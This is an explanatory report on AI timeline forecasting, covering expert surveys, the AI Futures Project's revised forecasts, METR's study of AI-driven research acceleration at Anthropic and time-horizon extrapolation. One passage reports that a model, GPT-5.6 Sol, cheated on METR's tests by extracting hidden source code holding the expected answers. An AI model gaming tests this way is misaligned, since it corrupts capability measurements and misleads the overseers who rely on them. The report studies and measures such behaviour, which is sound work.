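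"What is the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028?" is a fixed-years question, and "When do you think it's as likely as not?" is a fixed-probabilities question. If forecasters react to wording as the survey's respondents did, their answers to the first will imply a later date than their answers to the second. Wording has less effect on forecasters who work from a full probability curve, since both answers come from the same curve, but people who give a number in an interview usually don't have such a curve.

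The estimates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. The survey's much-quoted result of a 10% chance for all tasks by 2027 is an average of everyone's probabilities. Adamczewski found that at early dates this average is higher than the median respondent's probability, because a minority gave high probabilities. When he pooled the task and occupation questions and took the median, the chance did not reach 20% until 2048. He is not at all confident that the median is the better method. He thinks the disagreement among experts matters more than any single date, since a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

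AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the date for all tasks has moved from 2047 to 2042 and the date for all occupations from 2116 to 2098, which still leaves a gap of 56 years. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the newest large survey of the field does not capture their reaction to the models of 2025 and 2026.

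Its sample may be biased toward later or earlier dates. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio says that the sample probably includes too few staff at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. That would make the dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, raises the opposite worry that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. Most groups replied to the 2023 edition at similar rates, which is some evidence against bias in who answers but doesn't address bias in who is invited.

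These surveys are a poor guide to AI research in particular, since "all tasks" includes plumbing and surgery. Respondents in 2023 also assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them.

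Survey questions can also be misread when the results are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from the blogger titotal. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23% if she expects that share of the panel to call it rapid.

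### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project is the best-documented case of changing forecasts because its members publish their reasons. The table shows the median forecast for AGI, defined as TED-AI, from each of its two longest-serving forecasters.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
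| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to 2028, after about two years at 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* attributes the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real work. Lifland was more cautious from the start. Two versions of their model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for possible errors or omissions in the model.

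Both estimates moved later during 2025. In July, Lifland cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some people down. In November, Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The project replaced its model in December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The change was largely because its authors now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding.

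Newspapers made this revision look as if one man had backed away from his forecast. Several confused the most likely year with the median and mistook the default date on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view. That date came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and the latest models kept to the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues had been assuming that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, and he could have judged differently from the same data.

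In August the project added two other ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Both gave much the same dates as the time-horizon method, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The forecasters admitted that they might have chosen their inputs with the expected result in mind, though they had tried not to look at the result.

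Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. The new evidence therefore contradicted the assumption that had pushed the dates back in December 2025, which was that AI would speed up progress only slightly before full automation.

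### Responsive, or uninformative?

Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something new, but a revision they could have predicted is a fault. If a forecaster could have known in September that they would move to an earlier date in November, they should have given that date in September.

Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saying that many of the November updates look like people making up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

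Forecasters had grounds to discount Anthropic's claim until someone outside the company had looked at the data, because Anthropic was describing its own product. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave company researchers' predictions some weight, though not much. But a forecaster who half believed Anthropic should still have moved their estimate part of the way before November. The AI Futures Project published nothing between August and November, so we can't tell from its record whether its members did.

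The reversal is more troubling. The project's dates depend heavily on how much AI is speeding up research now and how fast that speed-up is growing, and nobody measures either well. When the best guesses change, the dates move by years, and the next measurement could move them back. This suggests that the forecasts contain little information about which year to expect.

The estimates may be more informative about the decade than about the exact year. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020, but from November 2020 to January 2026 it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. In that time AI went from a curiosity to a tool that writes most of Anthropic's code. Since his median moved so little while AI changed so much, it was probably not arbitrary. Lifland's median moved much more, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, mostly toward Kokotajlo's.

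A forecast for a date two years away is especially sensitive to small changes in the median. If the lognormal curve from the previous section, with its wide spread (σ = 0.8), starts at the end of 2026, a median at the end of 2030 gives a 19% chance by the end of 2028, while a median at the end of 2027 gives 81%. Both medians fall within the range of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts since 2020. The same shift would raise the chance by 2040 only from 94% to nearly 100%.

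After titotal examined the model's code and criticised it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the AI Futures Project defended publishing uncertain forecasts by comparing its work to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects a war game to predict the war, but an army that has played one is less surprised. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also recommends plans that would still make sense if the forecast turned out badly wrong. This is a good reason to write scenarios but no reason to trust a particular date, which the project rather concedes by comparing its work to a war game.

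### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the clearest recent misses, forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. Kokotajlo's 4% estimate is one example. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

How bad these misses are depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide range. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3 times. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, its contribution is roughly 1.2 times, and Greenblatt was right. He has admitted a clearer mistake. In April he wrote for Redwood Research that he had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but that it now seemed to be around 20 times as long.

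Older forecasts gave even later dates. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need, using biology as a guide, and got a median arrival date of 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says even 2043 now seems rather late. Nobody can check either date before AGI arrives, but Cotra's own expectations have clearly changed a lot.

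The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also look too slow on one question that may already be settled. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI announced such a solution in 2026. If the proof holds up, AI did in about one year what the more doubtful quarter thought it was unlikely to do in fifteen. The more confident quarter would have been right that it would happen, but a forecast for 2040 doesn't tell us how soon they expected it.

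Forecasts that proved too early are easy to find among company leaders. Elon Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, a date that has now passed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* includes both his prediction and one by Dario Amodei, who said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Researchers have also made forecasts that were too early. Grace and colleagues found that, for 15 of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, the 2023 respondents gave a later date than the 2016 respondents, even though their date for all tasks together was 14 years earlier.

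People have checked *AI 2027* more closely than any other forecast, and assessments of its accuracy keep changing. Early in 2026, the project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The project replied that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the predicted level at the time of the assessment, had since exceeded the prediction.

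By August the overall grade was 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues named some clear errors, such as the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Their biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. In November they concluded from METR's report that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A similar measure had stood at 17% earlier in the year. Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast in between, or at least one of those estimates was badly wrong.

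Kokotajlo's reputation rests on a 2021 forecasting essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a basically reasonable history of the next four years, written before ChatGPT existed. The essay predicted American restrictions on chip exports for 2024, but they came in 2022, and it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. One good forecast is also weak evidence of skill when many people were making predictions and readers remember the one that came true.

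Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 will be tested within months. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it unlikely to come true.

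## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that its use of AI was probably the main reason. METR had what it called unprecedented access to the company's internal data. Nobody has published a comparable outside investigation of OpenAI or Google, so we have only the figures those companies release about themselves. The benchmark scores that show the doubling at Anthropic are public, but Anthropic removed much of the other evidence for it from METR's published report, along with METR's reasons for believing that AI was the cause.

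### How METR investigated Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, assessing whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether some shortage would soon end it. Its staff would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Ideas in AI get harder to find, and much of the progress depends on ever larger training runs, so a company that wants to speed up probably needs a remarkable increase in something else.

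Anthropic gave METR its internal models' benchmark scores, data on how much compute each kind of training used, and records of how efficient its methods had become over the years. METR also saw how many people worked at Anthropic and who was behind which advances. It read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of this evidence, so outsiders have only METR's summary, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces.

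The most valuable data concerned unreleased models, because a released model shows what a company could do some months ago. Three of the recent unreleased models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. Without data on these three, METR could have said little about Anthropic's pace in the autumn.

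The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to share information in a few cases. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. They were probably the best-informed people at Anthropic on this question, but their involvement means that METR partly relied on Anthropic to understand the company's data.

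Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, so readers have some reason to ask who paid. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

### Twice as fast as what?

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before it.

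On an index of this kind, steady exponential improvement is a straight line, and a line twice as steep means capabilities double in half the time. The new line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old one must have risen by about 15. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the same rule holds for Anthropic's index, the time horizon's doubling time fell from about four months to about two.

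The confidence interval only describes how well the lines fit the scores. METR's overall judgement also allowed for doubts about the index itself, and was more cautious. Most of the project team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and there was real disagreement within the team.

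The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic may have sped up further over the summer, but the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval, so it could also be noise.

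Some critics think the acceleration was really a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models, and one unusually good model can steepen a trend line drawn through all the points. METR disputed that there was only a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's public chart to allow for both a jump and a change of pace. With a jump at Mythos, the later line was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times as steep after allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to start benefiting from Mythos.

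So the jump explains some, but not most, of the acceleration. Both of dprkay's figures fall within METR's interval, and dprkay guesses that the pace is about double now but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. There are few data points and their error bars are large, and dprkay admits that the change in slope might just be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

Naam raises a different objection, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the rest of the field. A company that is behind can copy methods that have worked elsewhere and, for a while, improve faster than the leaders. METR lists a version of this, an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025, among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But catching up seems unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, because the boost should end once a company reaches the front, and METR's estimate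 rose when the newest models were added.

The index is also biased towards easily graded work. If Anthropic got better mainly at such tasks, the acceleration on messier work might be much smaller. But METR also saw signs of the opposite error, with the AECI growing more slowly than the models' effect on real work. It added that some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently. METR does not estimate the size of either error, and readers cannot do so from the public version.

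### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic kept increasing the amount it used for training, but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Applying that share to the measured speed-up of 1.9 times gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues calculated. At the top of METR's plausible range, AI's contribution would be 2.6 times.

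The 80% figure is for October, not the whole year. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since then. AI therefore contributed a smaller share of progress over the whole year than at the end of it.

Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers in the public version, and two of them pointed to hiring. One thought it was the most important cause, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't evaluate it.

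Another possible explanation is increased spending. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis doesn't determine how much came from AI. These explanations partly overlap, since a company that pays for thousands of AI agents to write code and run experiments is both spending more and using AI to do research.

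An earlier speedup gives another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). People made that advance with very little help from AI, and a similar one in late 2025 would have produced much the same chart at Anthropic. METR had internal records that could help distinguish such an advance from a speedup caused by AI, but outsiders have only the chart.

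Even if the 80% figure is right, it mostly describes people working with AI, though METR reported "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. So Anthropic had doubled its pace without AI that could make those contributions on its own, which autonomous self-improvement requires.

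METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within 12 months. It considered whether Anthropic would run out of better algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The 12 months end in November 2027, more than a year before the two-year period ends.

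### What outsiders cannot check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers can see the AECI scores and some quotations from staff, but not METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, which Cotra notes are redacted. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. These two findings matter most for whether the acceleration will continue, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

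Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He also cited commercial secrecy. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such evidence while saying AI will soon double its pace of progress, and he points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data about its own research.

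McCandlish's argument is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but it can't show that the speed-up is real, since a company would want to keep its methods secret either way. Publishing everything might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

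Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

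In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's findings a few days later and thought the company already had. These positions are closer than they seem, because METR's measured figure of 1.9 is just short of two, with an interval that extends well to either side, and the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress as well as past progress. Whether the threshold has been met could also depend on the baseline, because METR compared 2026 with an average over 19 months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate.

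On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report that Anthropic had issued in August covering models up to 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the report, and it said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

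One result in the August report did suggest a large step. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It isn't clear what 62.8% means in practice, but it probably doesn't mean that the model could replace three in five researchers, since METR found AI only assisting researchers a few months later.

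### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff report a much bigger change than the benchmarks show. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). In October 2026, users of the best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

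An earlier figure put the productivity of Anthropic employees using a Mythos model at four times what it would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what this would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, with no AI and no extra tiredness. The gain would have to apply to meetings and thinking as much as to coding. Redwood Research considered a gain this large very unlikely. Staff who answer a quick poll may be estimating something looser, such as how much more code they write.

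People have also badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. It actually made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. An error of the same proportion would reduce Anthropic's figure of 12 times to a little over eight, though there is no good reason to expect the same proportion with much stronger models.

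Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value rises less than speed because people do some extra work that isn't needed, such as making more charts than are useful. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR thought even these figures might be too high.

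Surveys of staff can also make AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

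The 12-times figure is hard to dismiss altogether because it roughly agrees with METR's other evidence. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would need to be about ten times as fast for overall progress to double. But she made several uncertain assumptions, and agreement between two very uncertain numbers does not make either much more certain.

### What the companies count

Another measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. These shares are a weak measure of the pace of research, because even if AI wrote all the code, someone would still have to decide what it was for.

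Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure something closer to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the score would be too high if they applied "leads" too loosely. The 26% figure is compatible with METR's finding about assistance if it excludes the most important parts of training, and METR's report suggests that it does.

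OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A system that needs this much help is still useful, but it is far from the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

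OpenAI has also published how often its AI succeeds at real tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind did the same when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used these data to estimate the length of the longest tasks the AI could complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of that time. Even after correcting for that difference, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times as long.

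Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes are for OpenAI and Google, so they don't rule out a doubled pace at another company. An assistant can also save a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose a job takes a researcher two hours. She gives it to an AI system that fails half the time, and each attempt takes her five minutes to set up and check. On average she needs two attempts, so she spends ten minutes on the job, one-twelfth of the time she would have spent without the AI.

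This only works if she can recognise a failure in five minutes. She usually can when code either runs or crashes. But if the AI has chosen the wrong experiment, she might not find out until she has used a month and a lot of computing power, in which case an AI that is right half the time would have slowed her down.

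## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

Most forecasters start with something they can measure, such as the length of task that AI can complete. They work out how fast it has been growing, decide how high it would have to rise before a laboratory could manage without human researchers, and calculate when it will get there if the growth continues. If the measure doubles at regular intervals, the calculation takes one line:

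waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The base-2 logarithm of the required growth factor gives the number of doublings. A measure that must grow eightfold needs three doublings, which take a year at four months each. Forecasters disagree about the current level, the required level and the doubling time, and defensible choices for METR's time horizon give dates from January 2027 to June 2031.

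### How fast the time horizon grows

METR finds a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks take humans longer, and reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the result is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample of its peers.

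A constant bias in the human times would have a modest effect on the forecast date. If METR's people took four times as long on every task as a laboratory's own staff, every horizon would be four times too long. The doubling time would stay the same, so the forecaster would have to add two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. A bias that grew with task length would cause a larger error because it would also distort the growth rate.

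Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the length of tasks that successive models could complete. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. A forecaster who fits the whole series therefore gets a later date than one who starts with o1. The shorter doubling time is the better guide if reasoning models sped up progress permanently, but not if the boost was temporary.

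METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most models' new scores stayed within their old margins of error, but the trend changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

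All these growth rates are uncertain because the recent scores are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon had doubled every 4.8 months since o1 if the true figure was 5 hours, and every 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Epoch's capability index is a useful check on the growth rate. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

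Both are close to METR's recent trend and well below the doubled pace that METR found inside Anthropic. Some of this agreement with METR is expected, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested. Epoch AI also warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. Nobody knows what score on the index would amount to automated research, so forecasters tend to convert scores into another measure before they calculate a date.

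Anthropic's own index shows how much the choice of period can matter. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures (separate from the AI Futures Project), reports two estimates the company made of the index's growth after Claude Mythos Preview. Growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a factor of 4.28) if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends almost entirely on a single jump between two models, and Opus 4.7, released days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

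### Where METR's tasks ran out

METR can only measure a model that fails some of the tasks. If the model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is beyond the longest task, where the curve is guesswork. Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even in the larger suite, only five of 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable.

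Others estimated a figure for Mythos Preview from its score on Anthropic's index. Benjamin Todd got about 40 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and Forecasting AI Futures got 87. The difference between 16 and 87 hours is 2.4 doublings, so at four months per doubling it moves the final date by almost ten months.

Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. That range covers 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace, and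 METR did not consider any figure in it a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. These tasks can show whether a model is good at AI research, but a forecaster can't extend a trend from them.

On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. So growth had not slowed, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

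### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, and a laboratory could automate its research once the horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 125 times as long, or almost seven doublings. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in December 2027 if each doubling took three months, in July 2028 if each took four, and in April 2030 if each took seven.

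A forecaster might choose a lower threshold of 167 hours, about a working month, which is 3.4 doublings away. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add two doublings to the wait, because Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Required horizon | Doublings | Every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
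| 16 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | December 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 167 hours | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80% | 2,000 hours | 9.0 | June 2028 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 4 hours at 80% | 167 hours | 5.4 | July 2027 | January 2028 | May 2029 |

The middle result in the first row is July 2028. A seven-month doubling time would make that date 21 months later, lowering the requirement to a working month would make it 14 months earlier, and requiring 80% success would make it eight months later. The doubling time therefore affects the date most, if seven months is still a serious possibility. The required level matters more to a forecaster who considers only the recent range of three to four months.

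The November figures give similar dates. If Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing it, then 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month by April 2027 and 2,000 hours in May 2028.

### How long a task is long enough?

Nobody has much evidence for the 2,000 hours. In August Lifland and colleagues called this a huge weakness of the method, and said it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Besides taking more time, long projects require people to decide what to do next as the results come in. A system might be able to finish every well-defined task in a laboratory without being able to do this.

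The two changes Kokotajlo made in April show how much a forecast can depend on judgement. With the four-hour starting point above, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 16 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward by another six. The resulting date, March 2029, is still later than his published median of mid-2028, because in the model he and his colleagues use, AI progress also speeds up along the way.

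One guess about the required level may already have proved too high. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies once horizons reached about six months of work. METR reported roughly that much acceleration at Anthropic, most of it from AI, when the best public models had a horizon of about a week. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than the public ones, and METR's estimate might be too high. Even so, AI seems to have become useful for research at a much shorter horizon than predicted. It might also replace researchers at a shorter horizon than forecasters assume, but replacing them could still require far more capability than helping them does.

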